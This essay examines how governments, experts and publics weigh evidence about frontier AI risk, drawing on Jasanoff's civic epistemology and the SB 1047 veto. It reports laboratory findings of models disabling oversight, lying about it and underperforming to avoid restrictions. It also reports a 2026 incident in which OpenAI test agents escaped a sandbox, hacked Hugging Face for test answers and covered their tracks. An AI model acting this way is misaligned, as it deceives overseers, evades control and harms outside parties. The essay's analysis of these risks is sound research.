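# How governments, expert bodies and the public judge evidence about frontier AI risks

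## What counts as evidence about frontier AI risk, and who judges it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single general-purpose system can write prose, program a computer, read images and answer questions in law or chemistry, whereas earlier AI software did one job. A few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The harms that people fear include fraud with imitated voices, which criminals already commit, help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and AI systems that operate outside anyone's control.

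Governments, expert panels and citizens all have to decide which of these fears to take seriously. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the evidence base as "uneven". It finds robust data on cybersecurity and harm from AI-generated media, but has to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on systems nobody has built yet.

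### The kinds of evidence

Recorded incidents are the easiest kind of evidence to understand. They show that something can happen outside a laboratory, so they can't be dismissed over unrealistic test conditions. But they don't show how often it happens. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and faked intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. A rising count may mean more harm or only more reporting. Incidents also provide evidence only after harm has occurred, so they would be of little use for a harm that society could not recover from.

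A capability test measures what a system can do under set conditions. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools and little human direction) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A high score is good evidence that the ability exists, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, and because some models have scored below their ability when experimenters told them that a high score would bring restrictions. Tests can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's results before release and its behaviour in the real world. They cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing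 conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

Laboratory studies of behaviour examine what a model tends to do with its abilities. Experimenters gave models a goal and told them to reach it "at all costs"; some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. The instruction can fairly be said to partly invite this result. Such studies show that a behaviour is possible, and sometimes how it arises, but rarely how often it would occur in ordinary use. Studies of how a behaviour arises are often more instructive than dramatic demonstrations. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a different goal from the one its trainers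 intended, and nothing in training had revealed the difference.

Trend projection extends a measured curve into the future. The length of task that agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. At the end of 2025, agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, which is consistent with that rate. The half-hour figure is now a year old, and the trend implies that it is too low today. A projection is reliable only while the causes of the trend persist, and Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, a steady pace and a sharp acceleration all plausible between now and 2030. Task length also does not directly measure harm.

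Researchers use theoretical arguments to work out what would have to be true for a harm to occur. The mathematicians Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about losing control of machines decades before anyone had a system to test. The current version of the argument has three conditions: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and run somewhere that gives them the opportunity. Researchers can use these conditions to decide what to measure, and sceptics can see which premise to dispute, but the argument doesn't provide a probability of harm.

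The remaining kind of evidence is expert judgement, which people turn to when the other kinds run out. Experts mostly weigh those other kinds, and the value of their judgement depends on how good they are at questions like this one, which is hard to know for events without precedent. Their answers differ widely. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described experts looking at the same evidence, some of whom thought risks such as loss of control were decades away while others thought societal-scale harm was possible within a few years. The 2026 edition attributes the disagreement over loss of control to different expectations about future capabilities, how systems will behave and where people will deploy them. More data on present systems would settle only part of this disagreement.

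### The July 2026 incident

Evidence for a risk can shift from laboratory findings to real-world incidents. When Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2025, the evidence that AI systems could evade oversight came largely from laboratories. Researchers had seen rudimentary forms of this behavior, but the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Seven months later, there was a large incident to debate.

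OpenAI switched off the usual safety restrictions on some of its new models and tested how well they could hack in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) recounts how the agents got out, reached the internet and, without any human directing them to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, announced that an autonomous AI agent system was behind it and went to law enforcement before it knew whose agents they were. California later alleged in a legal complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

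The incident shows that AI agents can leave a test environment and enter a real company's systems unprompted. It shows much less about ordinary use, since these agents had hacking assignments and no safeguards. It is also unclear how much of the ability was new. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, told Henrys in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that his firm's agents already got similar results without the latest models. If he is right, the frontier models were a smaller advance than the headlines suggested, and the danger is more widespread.

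### Who judges, and on whose word

Companies, legislators and enforcers use such facts to make different decisions. A company decides whether to stop a test or release a model, and what to publish. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, points out that developers still largely choose how to test, what result justifies release and how to disclose incidents, so the company is the first to judge the evidence and often the only one. Legislators decide whether to write a new rule. Agencies and state attorneys general decide whether they have grounds to enforce existing law.

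A court decides a narrower question. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the judge will have to decide whether the company's conduct was an unfair business practice and a public nuisance under state law. The judge need not consider the long-run dangers of AI. Expert advisory bodies assess for decision-makers what the evidence supports, but have no power to make rules, and the international reports deliberately do not recommend policy. Citizens decide whom to trust and how to vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at that month's US midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

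Nearly all of these judges depend on testimony they cannot check. Training a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders cannot simply repeat the work. The developers hold the training data, the internal test results and the logs, and outsiders often cannot use their most capable models at all. Bengio and colleagues call these gaps "information asymmetries". Most senators and courtroom judges could not interpret the logs even if they had them, but they can decide whom to believe.

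A person or body has epistemic authority when their standing leads others to accept their factual claims without checking them. It is reasonable to rely on such authority, as patients do with doctors. But doing so is awkward with frontier AI, because the people who know most about the systems mostly work for the companies that sell them.

In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators depended on OpenAI for the records and on AI for much of the reading. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had six days at OpenAI's offices. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they could study the logs only there, and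 only those from the week of the attack. OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 very long transcripts, too many to read, so they had AI models analyse them. Wijk found those models "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents under investigation. Their report is still the best outside account, and people without access to the logs have to trust it.

Legal force helps somewhat in getting companies to reveal evidence they have not published. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and it had publicly disclosed 27. The larger number is still the company's own count, not a tally of separately confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California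 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes.

Some basic facts remain in dispute, including whether OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face before Hugging Face went public about it. Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026) reports that it did not. OpenAI has said that Reuters' account contains inaccuracies but has not answered when asked what they are. Gold's account is that OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity separately, but it gives no date. Readers can choose between these accounts only by deciding which source deserves more trust.

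### Truth, credibility and grounds for action

People arguing about frontier AI risk often mix up three questions: whether a claim is true, whether its source is credible, and whether the evidence is enough to act on. Answering one does not settle the other two.

An internal OpenAI team saw in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, responders traced it to agents moving through the network, and the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The staff accepted the evidence as real but judged that it did not justify stopping. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that OpenAI later conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

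In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although nobody had shown that the models would do so.

When people cannot examine a claim themselves, they can use the source's credibility as a rough guide to whether it is true. OpenAI has a commercial reason to advertise its models' capabilities and, since the lawsuit, a legal reason to play down its own fault, but any particular statement it makes could still be true. An honest source may also have evidence too weak to justify a law.

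Whether evidence is enough to act on depends partly on the consequences of acting too early or too late. The international reports call this problem the "evidence dilemma", which has become the standard term. Bengio described it in 2025 as a consequence of fast and unpredictable progress. Measures that governments take early, on limited evidence, might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities jump suddenly. The 2026 edition adds that early action might be harmful or entrench measures that do not work. It also attributes more of the problem to the evidence itself, which is slow to emerge, hard to assess and often held by the companies.

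Governments can do little about the pace of progress in the short run, but they can require companies to hand over what they know. Such a rule makes sense whatever the evidence turns out to show. It does not remove the dilemma, because some of the missing evidence does not exist anywhere yet. People have long disagreed about how much proof other measures should need.

### Four readings of one incident

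OpenAI called the July events an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it was sharing early findings partly to help others calibrate what models can now do. To a developer, the incident is an alarming measurement of capability, and the remedy is better safeguards, which the developer itself controls. By November, a company spokesperson was describing the problem as one that every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta called the attack "foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He and OpenAI can both be right, because an unprecedented event can show something new about what AI can do and still follow plain warnings, which bear on who is to blame.

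Evaluators want to know why the agents acted as they did. METR's open questions, listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, include whether the agents actively deceived people, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Answering them all could take months. In six days, investigators found that the agents had been working on tasks that OpenAI's researchers had accidentally made impossible, had falsely assumed that the grading system would fail them for cheating, and had covered their tracks. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which fell outside the investigation's agreed scope, was probably more important for judging severity. In the essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*,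 one of the investigators went beyond the joint findings and called the incident a major warning shot. This is expert judgement added to the evidence, and the essay presents it as a personal view.

Legislators can act on less evidence. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, believed the incident was unprecedented but added, "I can't know for sure because reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary." His uncertainty is itself evidence for the mandatory reporting he wants, and he doesn't need to explain why the agents misbehaved. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, focused on OpenAI's conduct. He called it reckless that testing continued after the company had detected the behaviour, and gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

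A citizen who saw only the headlines might reasonably ignore the agents and ask whether these companies should be running such tests on their own authority. A September poll of 1,277 US adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, is consistent with that concern. It found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, while 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. We can't tell from the poll whether the Hugging Face incident changed anyone's mind. An Anthropic researcher had resigned earlier that month with a warning about human extinction, which may also have influenced respondents, and the share who saw AI as bad for society had risen only three points since August, which is within the poll's margin of error.

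## Civic epistemology and how political cultures decide what to trust

In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that a federal agency could not keep ignoring climate science without explaining why. The same year a British judge found nine factual errors in Al Gore's climate film but let schools show it with guidance notes. Germany had no such fight. A parliamentary commission had endorsed the science in 1990, and hardly anyone challenged it afterwards. All three countries had much the same research. Companies, senators and voters interpret the Hugging Face attack differently partly because they have different jobs and partly because of the country they live in.

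Sheila Jasanoff (2011), in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, uses these climate cases to extend a theory she had developed from biotechnology. Jasanoff works at Harvard in science and technology studies (STS), a social science that studies how people make, accept and dispute scientific knowledge. Her book *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany over about three decades. It introduces the term civic epistemology for a political community's settled ways of testing and accepting knowledge used for public decisions. Jasanoff's *Civic Epistemologies* emphasizes what publics expect of the state's reasoning. People may reject an expert claim that has not gone through the kind of test they expect, even when scientists agree on it.

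### The six dimensions

Jasanoff compares the three countries on six dimensions and gives each country an overall label.

| Dimension | United States: contentious | Britain: communitarian | Germany: consensus-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of public knowledge-making | Pluralist, interest-based | Embodied, service-based | Corporatist, institution-based |
| Public accountability | Assumes distrust; legal | Assumes trust; relational | Assumes trust; role-based |
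| Demonstration | Sociotechnical experiments | Empirical science | Expert rationality |
| Objectivity | Formal, numerical, reasoned | Consultative, negotiated | Negotiated, reasoned |
| Foundation of expertise | Professional skills | Experience | Training, skills, experience |
| Visibility of expert bodies | Transparent | Variable | Non-transparent |

Styles of public knowledge-making differ in who puts knowledge forward. In the United States, as in a common-law trial, interested parties bring their own experts and attack each other's, in the hope that this will expose bias and that the claims that survive will be sound. Britain relies more on particular people, usually with a long record of public service, to assess the facts on everyone's behalf. Such people are commonly praised as "safe hands". In Germany, parties and organised interests send members to a common body, which works out a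 position they can all support.

People who cannot check a claim rely on accountability instead. Americans rely on the courts, because they assume that officials and experts may be serving someone's interest. The British trust a person until that person lets them down. After hackers published the emails of climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009, a House of Commons committee investigated the researchers' honesty rather than their science, and cleared them. In Germany, an expert earns trust by holding a recognised position and doing what it requires.

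Demonstration here means the kind of proof that convinces a public. In the United States, it takes the form of sociotechnical experiments, which are trials that show witnesses a technology works. British publics prefer observation and common sense, and Jasanoff (2010) contrasts this preference for empirical proof with the American readiness to accept mathematical models. In Germany, much of the proof comes from the reasoned argument of a properly composed expert body.

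Objectivity here means whatever makes a judgement look unbiased. Americans try to keep interests out of the judgement, often by using numbers. Germans instead try to include every relevant viewpoint. *Locating the 'culture wars' in laboratory animal research* (Davies, 2021) applies the American and British accounts of civic epistemology to animal experiments. American reviewers look for statistical indicators of welfare before they will agree to larger cages, while Europeans will discuss a notion nobody can measure, such as an animal's "integrity".

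The foundation of expertise is what qualifies someone to speak. Americans look for professional skill in the subject, the British for experience, including experience of giving good advice, and Germans for formal training as well as skill and experience.

The last dimension is procedural visibility, or how much outsiders can see of an expert body's members, deliberations and reasons. It differs from public prominence, which is how widely people know and cite the body, because a famous committee can still meet in secret. *Back from the Brink*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces American openness to the 1940s, when businesses feared the government's monopoly on information and pressed for a law that would let them see how agencies reached their findings. The resulting Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 also let them challenge those findings in court. German expert bodies can be less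 open because the groups that might object are already represented on them.

### How three countries governed the embryo

Once doctors could create a human embryo in a dish, people everywhere had to ask what it was and who could decide that. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) starts from abortion law, which had already set the terms of the argument.

In the United States, the question went to court. The Supreme Court had treated abortion as part of a woman's constitutional liberty since 1973, and state courts had to decide who counted as a child's mother. In the Baby M case, New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce a surrogacy contract but gave custody to the couple who had arranged the birth. A California court later put a couple's genetic claim above the claim of the woman who had carried the child. In these cases, private parties with opposed interests argued and a judge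 chose, which fits the first two American entries. American expert advice was also highly visible. A federal panel on embryo research met in public in 1994, but its openness did not give it much authority. President Clinton rejected one of its main recommendations almost at once, and Congress soon barred federal funding.

In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that research on an embryo stop at 14 days, about when the first trace of the body's axis appears. Parliament wrote that limit into law in 1990. The same Act cut the limit for most abortions from 28 weeks to 24, based on a firm medical consensus, and Jasanoff found barely any debate about women's rights or the status of the embryo. A trusted chair, experienced doctors and a marker visible under a microscope were enough to settle the two limits.

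Only Germany saw a need to settle what an embryo is. Its Constitutional Court held that the embryo has full human dignity from the moment the egg and sperm nuclei fuse. Abortion therefore remained a crime, but a compromise completed after reunification made exceptions for women who had gone through counselling. Parliament banned research that destroys embryos in 1990. In 2002 it let scientists import stem cells from embryos destroyed before a fixed date, so that German demand could not cause more embryos to be destroyed. This combination of a reasoned principle and a negotiated exception closely fits the German column.

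The three countries differed more in their reasoning about abortion than in the results. When Jasanoff wrote, women in all three had fairly liberal access to abortion early in pregnancy. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which changed American policy drastically, but the American way of settling the matter stayed the same. Civic epistemology is therefore a better guide to where a dispute will be settled, and what kinds of argument will count there, than to who will win.

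### Where science ends and politics begins

The six dimensions rest on an idea that Jasanoff calls co-production, the subject of *States of Knowledge* (2004). It holds that people's ways of knowing the world and of ordering society develop together, and that neither simply causes the other. The EU's AI Act is an example from outside her work. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Developers therefore have to estimate and report that number. Training would involve these operations without the Act, but lawmakers made their number matter to the public, and they chose this measure partly because an office could administer it.

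Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) argue in *No funeral bells* that the facts societies act on have always carried values, because somebody had to decide what was worth finding out and how sure to be. They are responding to people who mourn a lost age of truth, and their point is narrower than the claim that facts are whatever powerful people say.

If science and politics are so mixed, attempts to separate them need explaining. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to build their authority by contrasting science with everything else. Advisers and politicians do it too. In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended that agencies keep the scientific assessment of risks separate from value-laden decisions about managing them, and regulators have repeated the rule ever since. *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff 2005) describes how President George W.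 Bush drew the boundary from the political side by treating stem-cell research as a matter of "ethics", on which elected leaders have the last word. The international AI safety reports make no policy recommendations, which is also a form of boundary work. This probably helps governments with opposed policies accept the reports, but the choice of which risks to cover is still partly political.

Jasanoff argues that countries check only part of what makes expert advice trustworthy. She distinguishes the body of knowledge, the individual expert and the advisory institution. Americans worry most about whether the science is pure, Britons about whether the expert is honest, and Germans about whether the committee includes everyone it should. Each country can therefore miss problems in the parts it checks less. For instance, peer review that catches a bad calculation will not show that a committee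 answered the wrong question.

Jasanoff's remedy is what she calls "technologies of humility" in a 2003 paper of that name, meaning habits of inquiry for problems that experts cannot fully calculate. She wants officials to ask how a problem has been framed, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how society will learn from what happens, as well as measuring costs and benefits. The questions are good, and it is easy to think of AI tests that skip them. But she gives no rule for weighing the answers, so two officials could both ask these questions and still disagree about whether to let a company release a model.

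### Collins and Evans: who counts as an expert?

Cardiff sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans thought that STS had become too reluctant to say who has expertise. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) describes a first wave of scholars who took scientists' authority for granted and a second who showed how much that authority depended on social processes. The second-wave scholars had made a good case for letting more people into technical decisions, but they had no way to decide who should still be left out, which Collins and Evans called the problem of extension.

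Collins and Evans treated expertise as something real that people acquire by spending time among those who have it. *From knowledge as domination to knowledge as governmentality* summarises the basis for this in Collins's work, which is that experts hold tacit knowledge that nobody can fully write down as rules. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while those with interactional expertise can only discuss it competently, as a good science journalist or a sociologist who has spent years with physicists might. Formal credentials are not necessary. Collins and Evans gave the example of Cumbrian sheep farmers who, after the Chernobyl accident, knew things about grazing and local soils that government scientists needed but ignored. That knowledge entitled the farmers to take part in the technical discussion. Other citizens had a right to a say in the political decision,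 but no special claim to be heard on how caesium moves through soil.

Jasanoff replied in 2003 that Collins and Evans start too late. Someone has to define the question before anyone can pick the experts, and institutions with their own histories usually do this. She also thought they had mistaken the purpose of participation. Citizens take part to hold power to account and to challenge how officials have framed a problem, even if they add nothing to the technical answer.

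Each side is right about a different stage of a decision. A government that wants to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen needs virologists and people who know how to test models, and a poll would be useless. If it wants to know whether a company should be allowed to run that test without telling anyone, the virologists' technical skill gives their opinion no extra weight. Collins and Evans's approach is better for the first question, and without something like it a government has no principled way to turn away a confident amateur.

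Collins and Evans's categories are harder to apply to forecasts about frontier AI. People who build large models plainly have contributory expertise in building them, but not necessarily in forecasting how those models will affect society, because nobody has the long practice at this that makes an expert. The categories also don't help determine whether an expert with shares in the company is being candid. Scholars are still working out what should count as expertise. Krick (2025), in *Professional Expertise, Scientific Knowledge, Citizens’ Insights and Non-Knowledge*, asks when claims based on practical experience deserve trust and how they differ from claims that are not knowledge at all.

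### AI in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China

Published comparisons of AI policy mostly study how governments talk about AI. Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, examined the visions of security in American, Chinese and EU government documents, and Mark (2025) studied how the same three jurisdictions define the problems that public-sector algorithms cause. *How national narratives drive AI policy* (2026) argues that their different national stories produce conflicting policies, and recommends cooperation in narrow technical areas where every side needs the same thing. These studies make it plausible that political culture affects AI policy, but differences in official stories don't establish that publics test claims differently. The matches that follow between AI governance and Jasanoff's six dimensions are therefore extrapolation, except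 where a study is named.

Jasanoff's table suggests that in the United States, interested parties will clash openly, use numbers to support their cases, and rely on courts to settle disputes. The reaction to the Hugging Face attack, which included a hostile senator and a lawsuit, looked much like that. Americans also argue about AI largely through benchmark scores. Releasing a half-understood product to hundreds of millions of users to see how it performs is very close to a pure sociotechnical experiment.

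Transparency is the entry that fails, as the tight limits on outside access to OpenAI's logs showed. The likely reason is that American openness laws came from businesses wanting to see into the government, so they open up agencies. With frontier AI, businesses hold the information and the government is among those asking to see it. The old laws do little to open up those businesses, so a public that starts from distrust can inspect less than it is used to.

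In Britain one would expect trusted people in or near government, quiet arrangements with companies and a case-by-case approach. The government's 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, each applying broad principles in its own field. Ministers put Ian Hogarth in charge of a new taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. It began by testing models that companies agreed to share, and had no statutory power to demand them. These arrangements are a fairly clear example of relational accountability. Hogarth, however, was a technology investor with no long record of public service. The institute's standing also rests on technical staff who run measured tests, which fits the American reliance on professional skills and numerical objectivity. Britain may have departed from its usual pattern here because the subject was too new for it to have any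 experienced "safe hands".

The table compares nations, so it has no column for the European Union. Germany's column is the nearest guide, and it would suggest that a broad set of organised interests negotiates a common text. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted in much that way. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on successive versions before publication in July 2025. The drafts were published, which made the process more visible than the German entry would imply. Inclusion also did not bring full consensus, since Meta took part in the debate and then refused to sign. The AI Act's training-compute threshold is a formal numerical rule of the kind Jasanoff associates with Americans.

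American officials have often treated European precaution as politics presented as science, as Jasanoff documents in disputes over genetically modified crops. She regards precaution as a legitimate response to uncertainty. More data would not easily settle a similar argument over AI, because the two sides would disagree about what the data are for.

China is the hardest case because Jasanoff developed her dimensions for democracies, where citizens can reject the state's reasoning and remove the people who offered it. The closest published guide is Davies's short account of Singapore, where the state controls permission for animal research and authority over daily practice is also concentrated. Davies warns that regulation in such a system is likely to follow the state's plans for innovation. If the same is true in China, officials would judge AI risk claims by their bearing on social stability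 and industrial policy, and outside experts would have influence when officials invite them.

Chinese practice partly fits this pattern. Providers of public chatbots must file with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment in which political content features prominently. But the regulator published its draft rules on generative AI for comment in April 2023, and by July it had weakened several of them, including a demand that companies guarantee the truthfulness of their training data. A 2024 technical standard specifies that providers keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and sets a 90% pass rate. These numbers look as formal as American ones, but they are meant for a regulator, whereas American numbers have to withstand challenges from opposing lawyers. Identifying a civic epistemology therefore requires knowing who may challenge the evidence as well as what form it takes.

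The Chinese public is sometimes involved too. *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* describes an essay by Hepeng Jia and Li Liu on pilot projects in public participation in China, including the country's first consensus conference, a meeting at which lay people question experts and write a report. Such projects show that officials sometimes want to hear from citizens, but not that citizens can make officials consider their views.

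### Does the theory explain, or only describe?

Explaining policy by civic epistemology can be circular. If a scholar infers from Germany's regulation of embryos that Germans seek consensus, she cannot then use that trait to explain the regulation. Jasanoff responds that the same patterns recur across abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and crops, and later in climate policy. That is evidence, because unrelated disputes would not necessarily follow the same patterns. But she chose the cases and interpreted the patterns herself, and three countries are too few to separate the effects of culture from those of constitutions, party systems or lobbying.

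The climate cases also show that the theory leaves much room for interpretation. German consensus on climate science held, which fits the theory. When Chancellor Merkel reversed the planned exit from nuclear power and protests followed, Jasanoff took the protests as a sign that the government had broken German norms. Consensus and its breakdown thus both count as support for the theory. She suggests that British scepticism about models may explain why Britain accepted the worst-case economic scenarios in the Stern report on climate change, but one could as easily have predicted that sceptics would reject them. She explains why Germans feared climate catastrophe so early by pointing to memories of bombed cities and a magazine cover showing Cologne cathedral under water, which is persuasive but draws on none of the theory's six dimensions.

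A simpler possibility is that governments choose a policy first, for economic or electoral reasons, and then give whatever kind of justification their public is used to. *Regulatory diversity*, a review of *Designs on Nature* in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that policymakers in every jurisdiction tried to use the authority of science to legitimate the position they preferred. If governments do work this way, civic epistemology would still determine which justifications the public accepts, but it would have much less influence on policy.

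Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, raises two other objections to Jasanoff's work. The first is that there is no reason to compare approaches that cannot move from one culture to another. The second is that an analyst who claims to be impartial should not go on to prescribe. The first objection is weak, because we can learn from an approach that would fail elsewhere, and Davies shows that regulatory practices do move between cultures, though their effects change. The second is stronger, because Jasanoff's call for humility is a political recommendation that her comparison of three countries doesn't prove.

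Covid-19 provided a later test, when every government faced the same virus within a few months. Jasanoff, Stephen Hilgartner and colleagues published an interim report on 16 countries, *Comparative Covid Response*, in January 2021. They sorted national responses into control, consensus and chaos, with Taiwan, Germany and the United States as the respective leading examples. They argued that existing settlements between citizens and the state mattered more than formal preparation. Neither the United States nor Britain did well, although an international index had ranked them first and second for preparedness in 2019.

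The German and American results match the 2005 labels. *Evidence-Based Policymaking in Times of Acute Crisis* supports the German result by describing a long tradition of advisory bodies that are close to government but independent of it. It also complicates the German label, because some of those bodies contain only scientists and others include ministries or interest groups.

Britain fits less well, because a communitarian country should have rallied behind its trusted advisers. Instead, the government at first did not publish the membership of its main scientific advisory group, and within months a rival group of scientists was holding its own meetings in public. *The English Government Hits Limits* finds that the government was not open enough about how it used expert knowledge. This may be the British system failing in the way Jasanoff's table would suggest, since trust in persons is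 fragile when nobody can see what they are doing, or it may be a sign that the British column is out of date. The Covid study can't show which, because its leaders included the theory's author, they devised the three categories when they could already see how countries had responded, and they published long before the pandemic ended. A stricter test would fix the predictions in advance and have people who don't know the predictions classify the countries.

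Jasanoff has an answer to the charge of stereotyping. In the seminar reported in STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, she said that she was not trying to label the three countries, and she listed variation within states as an open question. Labels such as "contentious" make that disclaimer easy to forget. *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, by Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, gives direct evidence against assuming that a country has a single view of AI. It compares the United States, China and Germany and finds that industry, government, academia, media and civil society contest the future of AI within each country. The table is safest to read as a description of which procedures a country's institutions reward, and it is a poor guide to what any given American or German believes.

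Transnational companies raise a different difficulty. Jasanoff's climate chapter treats them mainly as sources of a message, and reasons that because oil companies spread the same doubts everywhere, differences in how those doubts were received must come from the countries themselves. This reasoning works for lobbying, and it would work for an AI company's press releases. But a frontier developer also controls most of the evidence, often before the public in any country knows there is something to judge. It then issues much the same safety report in the United States, Britain, the EU and elsewhere. Jasanoff's seminar left open whether corporations might have civic epistemologies of their own. If they do, a German committee and an American court may apply their different tests to evidence that a few firms in California have already selected.

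## How much evidence governments should require before acting

Political culture influences what kind of proof a public will accept, but officials everywhere also have to set a standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a given action is justified. Courts set theirs by how serious a mistake would be. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt because jailing an innocent person is a grave wrong, whereas in most civil cases the court accepts the more probable account. Legislators have no agreed standard for new technologies. They have argued about one for AI mostly under the heading of "evidence-based AI policy". Hardly anyone can oppose that phrase, but people disagree about what a government should do while the evidence is thin.

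### The case for a high standard

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, oppose a high standard of evidence but quote a wide range of people who want one. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of older computer systems. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only the information a search engine would, restricting it makes it less useful to other users and protects nobody. Marginal risk is a sensible test for misuse, but it is harder to apply to loss of control because no older technology provides a baseline.

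Other advocates of waiting doubt that anyone can estimate the larger risks. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against, and that governments should therefore not act on them. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and warned that regulating hypothetical risks could hurt American competitiveness.

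A wrong rule can also outlast the facts behind it. Several governments chose which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers then began to get better results by using more computing power while a model is answering. This made the training figure a poorer guide to what a model can do. A legislature can correct such a figure, but companies will have organised their compliance around it, and some will profit from keeping it.

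The most careful version of the case for demanding strong proof applies that standard only to "highly committal" policy. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers set it out in a 2024 essay, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. On this view, the proof required should grow with the commitment, much as it does in the courts. The principle is reasonable, but it leaves open which policies are highly committal.

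### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

In 2024, California had to decide how much evidence to require before regulating frontier AI. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. According to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024), the bill aimed to stop people using such models for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and would have imposed a form of liability on developers. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, and a new state board would have set standards for audits. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

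Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 are easy to misreport. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a California-only approach might well be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues quote that line as a typical call for a high standard of evidence, but leave out his agreement with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

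Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. It would have missed a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous, while applying stringent rules to a large model doing the most basic tasks. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis", or a study of where AI capabilities are heading. A government can do such a study before anyone has been hurt, so his standard was less demanding than Lofgren's.

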